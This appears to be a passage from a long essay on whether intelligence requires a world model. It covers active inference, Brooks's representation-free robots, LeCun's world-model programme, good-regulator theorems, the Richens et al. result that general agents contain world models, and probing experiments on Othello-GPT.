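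The agent runs the same model forwards to choose actions. Wilson and colleagues explain that its preferences are probabilities instead of rewards, with preferred observations having high probability. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In simple cases, this is the plan with the highest sum of the information the agent expects to gain and its preference for what it expects to observe.

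Suppose the agent in the two-box task can either take another sensor reading or open a box. Let its preferences be 0 for finding the ball, −3 for an empty box and −0.5 for any reading, on a scale where each drop of 1 halves the probability. Information is measured in bits, and opening a box removes all uncertainty about the ball.

| Current belief | Take a reading | Open the likelier box |
|---|---|---|
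| Even odds | 0.28 − 0.5 = −0.22 | 1.00 − 1.5 = −0.50 |
| 80% sure of one box | 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32 | 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12 |

The agent therefore takes one reading and then opens the box that the reading indicates. If the agent disliked empty boxes more, it would take more readings. One of the theory's attractions is that it doesn't require a separate rule for curiosity.

Wilson and colleagues use the framework to define agency, not intelligence. By their criteria, an agent acts on its beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from a world model, and an observer can trace the actions back to these internal states. An active inference agent can't do anything without a model, although the model may be wrong. They write that "it is the model itself, not the correctness, that is important". Djordjevic (2026) reports in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* that Pezzulo, Parr and Friston go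 further, arguing that generative AI that only absorbs data lacks the loop between action and perception that real sense-making requires.

If engineers built an agent this way, we know it has a model. It is harder to tell with other systems, which Wilson and colleagues also hope to classify. They say that an active inference agent is always rational given its model, and that any odd behaviour comes from its beliefs, preferences or assumptions. Suppose an agent opens the right-hand box after its sensor reads "left" ten times. It may believe that the sensor is usually wrong, or it may know where the ball is and prefer empty boxes. Either description makes it perfectly rational, but a system with a simple rule to do the opposite of the sensor reading would behave the same way. Unless someone can inspect the mechanism, it is too easy to find a model that fits the behaviour.

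### Definitions that look inside

The O'Reilly essay gives the most direct definition. It proposes that intelligence derives from a model of the world in which a system operates, and that greater intelligence comes from richer, "runnable" models that allow more accurate predictions. A runnable model can simulate the consequences of an action without the system taking it. The essayist credits the hypothesis to Tenenbaum, with apologies for any distortion, and rejects behavioural measures, including the Turing test and Legg and Hutter's ability to achieve goals in many environments, because they describe what a builder should achieve but not how to achieve it.

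The essayist leans towards thinking a model is necessary but calls the question open. The essay's examples make this condition hard to apply. One is a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient towards food, which the essayist describes as acting on a very simple model of the world. If that counts as a model, it is hard to think of a successful organism without one, so the condition excludes almost nothing. Requiring a runnable model would exclude the bacterium, but the essay's claim that all natural intelligences rely on models would then need better evidence than bacteria.

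Pfister (2025), in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence*, starts from a definition that doesn't mention models. Intelligence is the ability to create new skills for achieving goals under previously unknown conditions. Pfister gets to the model in steps:

1. A skill specifies what to do under known conditions, so under unknown ones an agent may have no suitable skill.
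2. To create one, the agent has to determine how a possible action would affect its goal without performing the action. This is a prediction.
3. Predicting requires knowledge of how conditions develop, and that is a world model.

Step 2 leaves out trial and error. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings can sometimes act, see what happens and keep whatever works, provided mistakes do little harm. Pfister's argument is more convincing where mistakes do serious harm, which was Craik's point too. Pfister requires only that the model be viable, meaning that it helps the agent achieve its goals, so an inaccurate model could count as a good one.

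Djordjevic defines intelligence as a capacity to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure" with limited resources, and unlike most writers on this side offers a measure of it:

C_u = I(M; Z | H)

Djordjevic's measure of useful structure is the information that an agent's internal state, M, carries about the facts that matter for its goal, Z, beyond what its observations in the current episode, H, already provide. In a small example, one bit of an observation determines the right action and another is irrelevant. An agent that learns the rule stores only the relevant bit, while a lookup table stores both. The measure gives each of them exactly one bit of useful structure, so it does not distinguish the rule from the table. The table comes out worse only because it stores more, uses more energy and, on a measure of performance, copes with 54% of altered environments while the rule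 copes with all of them.

Another problem with the general formula is that it gives zero to the best possible record of a hidden fact, which a measure of internal models should not do. This example avoids the problem because it has no history. In the two-box task, the counter's number follows entirely from the readings. It adds no information about the ball for someone who already has all the readings, so its useful structure is zero. The same is true of an exact belief state.

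Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define intelligence by architecture. Their six components include senses that feed a shared representation, built-in drives, and knowledge structures that the system can revise. Like Chollet, they object that a test score mixes capacity with exposure. That is a reason to control for experience, but not a reason to require any particular architecture. They acknowledge that their definition is a stipulation and that "true" is a loaded word. They also distinguish human-like intelligence, which their components describe, from human-level intelligence. A system built quite differently might still perform as well as a person.

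### Robots without a central model

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". Most AI programs of the time turned sensor data into a description of the world, reasoned about the description and then acted. Brooks thought their designers had done the hard part themselves by deciding what the description should contain. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that move about and survive than to get from those creatures to people who play chess, and he took this as a sign that moving and surviving are the harder problems.

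He built robots in layers instead. The lowest layer of his robot Allen kept it from hitting things. This layer treated every object the sonar detected as a force pushing the robot away, and stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The next layer chose a new random direction every ten seconds or so. Another looked for distant places and steered towards them. Each layer connected sensors to motors and could work without the ones above it. Higher layers could override some signals in lower ones. Allen could cross a room full of moving people, but no part of it held a map of the room.

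Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered round the offices and collected empty drinks cans. Its modules coordinated mostly by sensing physical changes in the robot and its surroundings, so none had to send the others a message that there was a can. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

David Kirsh replied in the same issue of the journal, in "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?" He agreed that a surprising amount of skilled activity works like this, as long as the present situation contains enough cues to determine the next action. But he thought many activities don't meet that condition:

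- dealing with other agents whose behaviour one has to predict;
- taking precautions against dangers that are not yet perceptible;
- following advice or a new recipe;
- solving a problem before acting, such as how much paper a parcel needs.

Kirsh argued that these require concepts, which let a creature treat different situations as cases of the same thing and think about what isn't there. Some tasks are impossible without concepts, and others are much easier with them.

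The two-box task shows where the limit begins. A system that responds only to the latest reading gains nothing from further readings. The counter does benefit from them, because it keeps a record of something it can't currently perceive. Such a record is much less than what Kirsh means by a concept, but more than a reflex.

Brooks's own tradition moved in this direction. Maja Matarić, a member of his group, built a robot called Toto that stored landmarks in a network of behaviours and used them to find its way back to places. Brooks also co-founded iRobot, whose first Roomba vacuum cleaner (2002) had no map and covered the floor by bumping into things and turning. In 2015 the company introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build a map. The Roomba without a map was a commercial success, so a map was helpful but not necessary for cleaning floors. Kirsh argues that some other tasks do require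 an internal model. The definition of intelligence determines whether a creature that could do none of those tasks would be unintelligent or only less intelligent than a person.

### Where LeCun's programme stands

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced on 10 March that the company had raised $1.03 billion for systems "centered on world models". Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts its valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money. According to EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, AMI compares its models to the mental models people use "to reason and guide action", a description much like Craik's. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was still in a "research and building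 phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The funding shows that investors find the idea promising, but for measured results we have to look at V-JEPA 2 and its successors.

Those results are good but narrow. With a classifier trained to read its descriptions, V-JEPA 2 identified the action in 77.3% of short clips in a test of motion recognition. In cooking videos, its five best guesses about the next action included the right one about 40% of the time, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model. V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that supplied none of its training data. It brought the arm to within 4 centimetres of its target, and in June 2025 Meta announced success rates of 65–80% for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them somewhere else.

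For those longer tasks, however, the operators had already broken the task down for the system. They supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and the final result, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The advantage over predicting pixels is clearest in speed. *From Generation to Simulation* reports about 16 seconds of planning per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that generated video.

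*LeWAM* (October 2026) reports that a newer JEPA succeeded at planning in 89.7% of tasks involving contact with objects, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On longer tasks, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so the system still fails more than half the time. LeWAM also learns to produce actions directly, and its planner uses the world model to choose between sampled actions, so the gains can't be credited to prediction alone. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) describes robots that use V-JEPA 2 as an extra source of visual information for a network that goes straight from images and instructions to actions. This raised success by 7.4% on one simulated benchmark, but the robots used only the state representation and did not plan with a predictive model.

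LeCun's statements about language models varied in tone during 2026. In January he called them a dead end for superintelligence (Storyboard18, *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows*, 2026). In March he accepted that they were becoming very good at writing code but said this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, quoting Wired). In June he was milder, saying that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way", and that his own approach would not produce "a country of geniuses in a data center next year" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). In July he again argued that language models would not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world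 by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

By then language models were doing things few people would have expected of a dead end. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which the best score a year earlier was about 5%. But mathematics is symbolic, and LeCun can say he never doubted that language models could handle symbols.

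ARC-AGI-3 is harder for LeCun to set aside, because it consists of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting, much like the challenge that Lake and his co-authors set. People can solve all of the games, but no leading model reached 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard set-up, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Success at games on a screen does not show that a language model could control Herbert's arm. OpenAI also trains such systems with reinforcement learning, not only to predict text. LeCun could reasonably say that this is no longer the method he criticised, but then his forecast covers fewer of the systems that companies build.

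### A definition and a forecast

LeCun makes two claims that news reports tend to treat as one. His claim about what intelligence is says that an intelligent system can predict the outcomes of its actions and use those predictions to plan. He also forecasts that training on text will not produce such a system and that learning to predict video in an abstract representation has a much better chance.

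If a language model learned to do everything a person can do, including physical work through a robot, the forecast would be wrong. The definition might still hold, because training on text could have produced a predictive model inside the network. But if researchers understood the network completely and found no such model, LeCun would have to call the system unintelligent despite its abilities or give up the definition. Success for AMI would not prove the definition either, since it would also fit the view that intelligence is performance.

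LeCun connects the two claims with an argument about training. The News International reports his view that language models only predict the most likely next word and don't know facts. Like Vannacci, he infers what a network contains from what engineers train it to do. V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's own programme, shows why that inference needs evidence. It was trained mainly to fill in hidden patches of video, and no one taught it what motion was. Assran and colleagues credit it with a grasp of motion because a small classifier could identify the motion from its internal activity. Researchers can run the same test on a language model.

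## Does broad competence require a world model?

A network's abilities might settle what it contains, even though the way engineers trained it does not. If no system could pursue a wide range of goals without a model of its environment, a good enough record of doing so would prove that a system had one. Researchers have been trying to prove something like this since at least 1970, and the best-known result is also the weakest.

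### The good regulator theorem

A regulator, such as a thermostat, acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change model-making "from optional to compulsory". They argued that a designer who wants a good regulator has to build a model, and that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

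In their set-up, the system's condition and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They judge success by the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how much the outcomes vary. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and the best regulator makes it as low as possible.

Suppose a room is comfortable when the heater is on in cold weather or off in mild weather. A regulator that switches the heater on exactly when it is cold gets the same outcome every day. The theorem generalises from cases like this:

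1. Suppose that in one condition a regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Making one of the two actions more frequent and the other less frequent would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator is not the best.
2. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each condition.
3. If several actions would produce that outcome, the regulator can stick to one of them and lose nothing. It then has exactly one action for each condition.

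Conant and Ashby call this rule from conditions to actions a model. It doesn't have to predict anything or even distinguish one condition from another. If the room is so well insulated that it stays comfortable in any weather with the heater off, the best regulator leaves the heater off. "Off when cold, off when mild" is still a rule from conditions to actions, so under their definition a heater that can't turn on would count as a model of the weather.

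The measure of success is also odd. If hitting and missing are the only outcomes, their entropy is zero whether a hunter hits every bird or none.

Conant and Ashby claim less in their text than in their title. They admit that some regulators are just as successful without being models, such as one that tosses a coin between two equally good actions, and they call these "unnecessarily complex". So even with their definition of a model, the theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Richens and colleagues conclude that the theorem shows only that such a regulator has a deterministic policy, which they do not regard as meaningful evidence of a model. At most, the regulator's action is a state representation, as when you can tell from the position of a heater's switch whether it is cold outside.

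### A theorem that covers doorstops

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the 1970 theorem does not prove what its title claims, and offer a replacement that covers every good regulator. Their agent has internal states and sensors, and some of its environment may be hidden from it. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

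Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities. In a version of the two-box task where the sensor never makes a mistake, the agent has three internal states: "waiting", "go left" and "go right". It starts in "waiting" and moves to "go left" or "go right" when a reading arrives. The safe combinations are "waiting" with the ball in either box, "go left" with the ball on the left, and "go right" with the ball on the right. To find what the agent "believes" in each state, the observer lists the ball positions that appear with that state. While waiting, the agent believes that the ball could be in either box. After a "left" reading, it believes that the ball is on the left.

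The same theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. The observer therefore has to attribute to it one belief that never changes, roughly that things are as they should be and will stay that way. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with a detective's, which changes in complicated ways as clues come in. They do not think their theorem implies that engineers should start by building a model.

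Even a doorstop meets this condition, so the condition cannot help decide which machines are intelligent. The interesting question is how much the beliefs attributed to a system depend on its changing internal state. Virgo and colleagues leave measuring this to later work. They also stress that these beliefs depend as much on the observer as on the agent, because choosing different safe combinations would give the same agent different beliefs.

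### Choices that reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues assume much more about the agent than either of these theorems does and reach a much stronger conclusion. They show how to estimate the environment's real transition function from the agent's choices, with a bound on the error.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent has at least two possible actions and can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning that its policy chooses actions to suit the goal it is given. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A tester can combine these into a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then to the living room, then to the charger". The number of sub-goals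 in a sequence is its depth, n. A tester can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible policy for each goal. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that one value of δ holds for all goals up to a certain depth, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

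Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner sometimes fails to get over the raised threshold between two rooms. When it drives at the threshold, it gets across with probability P. A tester who wants to know P, but can't look inside the machine, gives it the following goal for some number k:

- either drive forward first, and then get across at most k times in 25 attempts;
- or reverse first, and then get across more than k times in 25 attempts.

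The first move only commits the machine to one of two bets and has no effect on the 25 attempts. The machine has to return to the threshold before each attempt, but it can take as long as it likes, so only P affects its chances.

If P is 0.7, the chance of at most 17 crossings is 0.488 and the chance of more than 17 is 0.512. A perfect agent therefore reverses first when k is 17. When k is 18, the chance of at most 18 crossings is 0.659, so it drives forward first. The tester raises k one step at a time, notes the first value at which the machine drives forward, subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts:

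(18 − 0.5) ÷ 25 = 0.70

An imperfect agent makes the result less exact. With δ = 0.1, the machine may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. This is true when k is 17, so the machine might switch one step early, and the estimate would be 0.66. When k is 16 or 18, the two bets are too far apart for the machine to choose the wrong one.

The tester repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state to obtain the whole transition function, which is a predictive model of the environment. The tester needs to know only the machine's first move for each goal, so the machine never has to carry out the goals during the test. The tester does have to know that the machine is competent, because the procedure would produce meaningless numbers from an incompetent machine's first moves.

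### How accurate does the model have to be?

The number of crossings in N attempts has an average of NP and a standard deviation of √(NP(1−P)). Richens and colleagues show that the value of k at which the agent switches lies within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the average. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening move takes one more, so N attempts have a depth of n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N then gives the main theorem:

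error ≤ √(2P(1−P) ÷ ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For 25 attempts, n is 51. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 45), or about 0.105. The following table gives other cases.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 451 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 22,001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

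Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so on goals of depth 451, its choices reveal as much about an event with P = 0.5 as those of a far more reliable agent on goals of depth 51. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with any success at very long tasks must have learned a highly accurate model.

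Rare events are an exception. When P is 0.01, an error of 0.021 is larger than P. A vacuum cleaner that gets over the threshold once in a hundred attempts has a 78% chance of never getting over it in 25 attempts. On these goals, a perfect agent would therefore make the same bets for any P below about 0.027 as it would if crossing were impossible. An agent can be very good at goals of moderate depth without having learned how often rare events happen, which could matter a great deal if the event were falling down the stairs.

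### Agents that want only one thing at a time

The bound is useless for goals with a depth of 1, because n − 1 is then zero. Richens and colleagues prove that a different method would not help, because even if an agent chooses perfectly among goals it has to achieve with its very next action, its choices put no limits on any transition probability.

If two buttons are equally likely to turn on a light, an agent that has to turn it on in one press can choose either button and act optimally, whether the probability of success is 0.1 or 0.9. More generally, an agent with only immediate goals needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. The agent in the vacuum cleaner example had to know more because it was comparing different numbers of successes over many attempts.

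This result helps to explain how Brooks's robots could work without a central model. Herbert had one job, collecting cans, and did it by reacting to what its sensors detected at the time. The theorem would apply to a version of Herbert that could follow long and varied instructions about the whole office, but not to the original. It also doesn't apply to the counter in the two-box task, because the counter has a single goal and can't move the ball.

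### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, collected by acting at random. They then recovered the model with a simpler procedure than the one in the proof. It compared runs of successes with runs of failures and used only the agents' choices.

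More experienced agents could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. The models' average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition that a single upper limit below 100% must hold for the failure rate on all goals. The method still worked, which is encouraging because no real system is likely to meet that condition.

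Asking about deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 at goal depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because the questions revealed what the agents believed, and agents with so little experience had many false beliefs.

The agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition function from its experience and used the estimate to plan. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can recover a model from the choices of an agent known to have one, but not that a model-free network trained on many goals would contain one. For such networks, the claim that they contain a model rests on the proof, which applies only if they are competent enough at the right goals.

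### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that acts partly at random can hide some of what it knows. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two bets about the threshold, its chance of success is always 50%, because the two bets' chances of success add up to 100%. Tossing a coin is therefore at least half as good as the best possible choice, but it reveals nothing about P. For this reason, Cifuentes has to assume a failure rate below one half. The tester then looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour the other bet. The limit on the error is looser than for an agent that doesn't choose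 at random. With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.189 instead of 0.105.

Cifuentes also shows that the tester can use simpler goals with only two alternatives, such as "cross the threshold three times in a row, or fail once". If P is 0.7, three crossings in a row have a probability of 0.343 and one failure has a probability of 0.3, so a perfect agent bets on the crossings. Four in a row have a probability of 0.240, so it bets on the failure instead. These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

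More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the theorem for random policies still holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. Suppose the two-box task has a lever that throws the ball into one of the boxes at random, the left one with probability P, and the agent has no sensor. Someone asks the agent to bet on whether the ball will land on the left more than 17 times in the next 25 throws. The agent will never find out whether it won, but it has to know P to bet well on all such questions.

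The proof works because the goals are about the true states. Cifuentes finds this strange, since an agent can then achieve a goal without knowing it has. He considers goals about what the agent observes instead. An agent that always observes the same thing can be perfect at such goals without knowing anything about the hidden world. How much an agent would have to know in less extreme cases is an open question.

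This matters for any definition that requires a model of things the system cannot observe. The theorem shows that an agent must know about hidden states if it is competent at goals that refer to them. It does not show that an agent must infer the hidden causes of its observations to predict or control them. An agent with no sensor could not have learned P by pulling the lever, so its competence would have to come from somewhere else, such as its designer. Real systems are usually between these extremes. For example, a robot that has to find the keys, not just produce an image of keys, has a goal about the true state and gets some evidence of whether it has succeeded.

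### Competence at some goals only

A single failure rate for all goals is a demanding assumption even when the environment is fully visible. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent cannot keep to a single failure rate at every goal depth if it chooses its actions from the present state and the goal alone, because small mistakes add up. An agent that is 99% as good as the best policy on one short task will be only about 10% as good if it has to succeed at that task 230 times in a row. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum depth, but it suggests that a guarantee about every goal is the wrong thing to ask for.

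Lu and colleagues instead consider each transition separately, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on the probability of that transition. An agent that does well on the goals about the threshold must have accurate information about the threshold, even if it is hopeless everywhere else. Their test asks the agent to choose between exactly r crossings and exactly r + 1 crossings in n attempts. Exactly r crossings are more likely whenever P is below (r + 1)/(n + 1), so each question compares P with one mark on an evenly spaced scale. For failure rates below one half, the limit on the error is:

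1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1−P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.055, roughly half the limit in the original theorem. But the second part of this limit does not shrink as the goals get deeper, so for the same P and δ, the original limit becomes better at a depth of about 500.

Before certifying a transition, the tester must check the agent's choices against the transition's true probability or a reliable estimate of it, which limits the test's practical use. An engineer with a simulator can use the test to find out which parts of the environment the agent knows, but nobody can use it to learn about an unknown environment from the agent's choices.

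Lu and colleagues show why some outside check is necessary. If an agent is bad at a set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be good. Someone who assumed the agent was competent would then recover the false model. As the previous section described, active inference has the same problem, because suitable beliefs and preferences can make any behaviour look rational.

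In their main demonstration, Lu and colleagues used a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write on the paper. These agents also planned with explicit models, so the result shows that the test can find the accurate parts of a model, but not that all capable agents have one.

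Real systems probably have something closer to knowledge in pieces, which makes whether a system has a world model less clear-cut. For example, a vacuum cleaner might have accurate information about every doorway it uses and none about the balcony.

### New goals and changed worlds

All of these theorems concern agents that pursue different goals in a fixed environment. The model they recover is predictive and need not be causal. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem concerns agents that keep the same goal while the environment changes. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model.

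As long as the wiring stays the same, the vacuum cleaner with the warning lamp can plan for any goal without representing whether the battery controls the lamp or the lamp controls the battery. After the repairman changes the wiring, a machine that treats the lamp as the cause might keep returning to its charger needlessly. To cope well with that change and many similar ones, it has to represent which thing affects which.

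Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They suggest that abilities may form a hierarchy, with each requiring a certain amount of causal knowledge. If so, "general" is ambiguous in a capability-based definition, and what the system must contain depends on which meaning is intended. Testing a system on a thousand goals in one flat could show that it has a predictive model of that flat, but showing that it has a causal model would require testing it in many altered flats.

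### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that an agent cannot be trained for a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model. They think this removes a main reason for preferring model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. They also suggest that the result could explain how abilities such as planning and imagination arose in nature, since an animal that must get many different tasks right the first time or die would also need a world model.

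They prove only that the agent's policy determines the transition function to within a certain error, so anyone who knew all the agent's choices could work out the transition probabilities to that accuracy. They say this shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Similarly, an astronomer could learn a good deal about the moon's orbit from a long enough table of high tides, but someone who looks up Tuesday's high tide in that table is not using a model of the moon.

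The theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it works inside, so a large enough lookup table would also qualify. This is an inference from the theorem's scope, as Richens and colleagues do not discuss lookup tables. For example, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. For goals with 25 attempts, the tester asks 25 questions about each probability, so a table of 50,000 first moves, one bit each, would answer them all. After its first move, the agent only has to keep returning to the right state and taking the right action, which requires a second table of 400 directions, one for each pair of a present state and a destination. The two tables would fit into a few kilobytes, and the agent would perform perfectly on every goal the proof requires. A table for all possible goals of that depth would be vastly larger.

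In this table, the answers about the threshold are 18 instructions to reverse followed by 7 to drive forward. The 18 reversals out of 25 record the probability 0.7, to the nearest whole instruction, so the table contains the information in a form that is not hard to read. The table also makes some use of it, because the answers decide which way the machine moves first.

But the machine uses each answer only for the question it belongs to. If it has to choose between crossing the threshold at least once in three attempts and another task with a 95% chance of success, its table has no row for that choice. An agent that stored the number 0.7 and knew how to calculate with it would find that the first option has a chance of 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and would choose it. The table's makers could add a row, as Block's programmers could for any conversation, but they would have to do the calculation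 themselves.

The theorem therefore gives supporters of an internal-model account less than the paper's title suggests. If they require only that a system contain the information in a predictive model, the theorem links their definition to the capability-based kind, because any system with broad enough competence meets it. If they require that the system consult a model to work out what to do, as Craik and LeCun do, the theorem leaves open whether a competent agent qualifies. They can still use the theorem as part of a longer argument. Nobody could build a lookup table for all the goals a person can pursue, so a real system with that range must generate its choices from something much more compact. A model and a method for planning with it would be compact enough, but the theorem does not rule out other compact mechanisms.

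Failure doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model, either. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have learned how its environment works and still choose badly because it plans poorly. A method based only on the agent's choices would then underestimate what it has learned, while examining its internals might reveal the rest.

They also argue that the theorem supports the search for models inside trained networks. A network's choices depend on its internal activity, so any model that the choices reveal must be encoded somewhere in that activity. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model is all in one place. The procedure in the proof collects answers to thousands of different goals. The activity behind each answer might reveal very little, just as a single row of the table reveals only one bit, and the model would appear only when all the answers were combined.

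## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers can examine a network's internal activity to find out where it keeps information about its environment and whether it uses that information. Much of the clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on games and puzzles, because researchers know exactly what there is to represent.

### Reading a fact and then changing it

Suppose a researcher has trained a network on the two-box task and wants to know whether it keeps a tally of the readings, as the counter does. They run it on thousands of series of readings, record the activity of 500 of its units after each series, and label each record with the true tally. They then fit a probe, which is a set of 500 weights, one per unit, chosen to make the weighted sum of the activity as close as possible to the tally. The network doesn't change while they fit the probe, and they test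 the probe on series they didn't use to fit it.

A linear probe like this one can only take a weighted sum of the network's activations. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can do some computing of its own, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. To be evidence of learning, either kind of probe must do much better on the trained network than on an untrained one, because a network with random weights still preserves information about its input, and a probe can recover some facts from it.

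Even a perfect probe establishes only a correlation. The network might hold the tally but choose its box in some other way. To find out, the researcher can change the activity so that the probe reads −3 instead of +3, then let the network continue. If it now opens the right-hand box, the encoded tally affects its choice. If it still opens the left one, either the network does not use this encoding or it has a second copy of the tally that the edit missed.

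### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs elsewhere on the board, and a disc placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 40.

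In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model had eight layers and represented each move with 512 numbers at each layer. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square a player can fill. The researchers did not give it the rules, show it a board or tell it which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

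The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move as most likely only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

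They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer for each kind of probe.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The extra layer cut the error rate by more than 90% with the network trained on random games, but hardly helped with the untrained network. This second result shows that the nonlinear probe could not compute the board by itself from traces of the moves.

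If a white disc lies between a black disc and an empty square, Black may play on the empty square because that would trap the white disc. If the middle disc were black, this line would no longer make the move legal. Li and colleagues intervened inside the network to make changes of this kind. Starting partway through its layers, they adjusted the activity in small steps, each chosen to raise the probability that the nonlinear probe assigned to the new colour. They had to repeat the edit at every later layer because the network otherwise tended to restore the original colour from its other information about the game.

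They made 1,000 such edits. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors every illegal move among them and every legal move missing from them. If the network had ignored the edits, it would have averaged 2.68 errors per position, but it averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the training games could not have included those boards, so the network could not have stored the answers.

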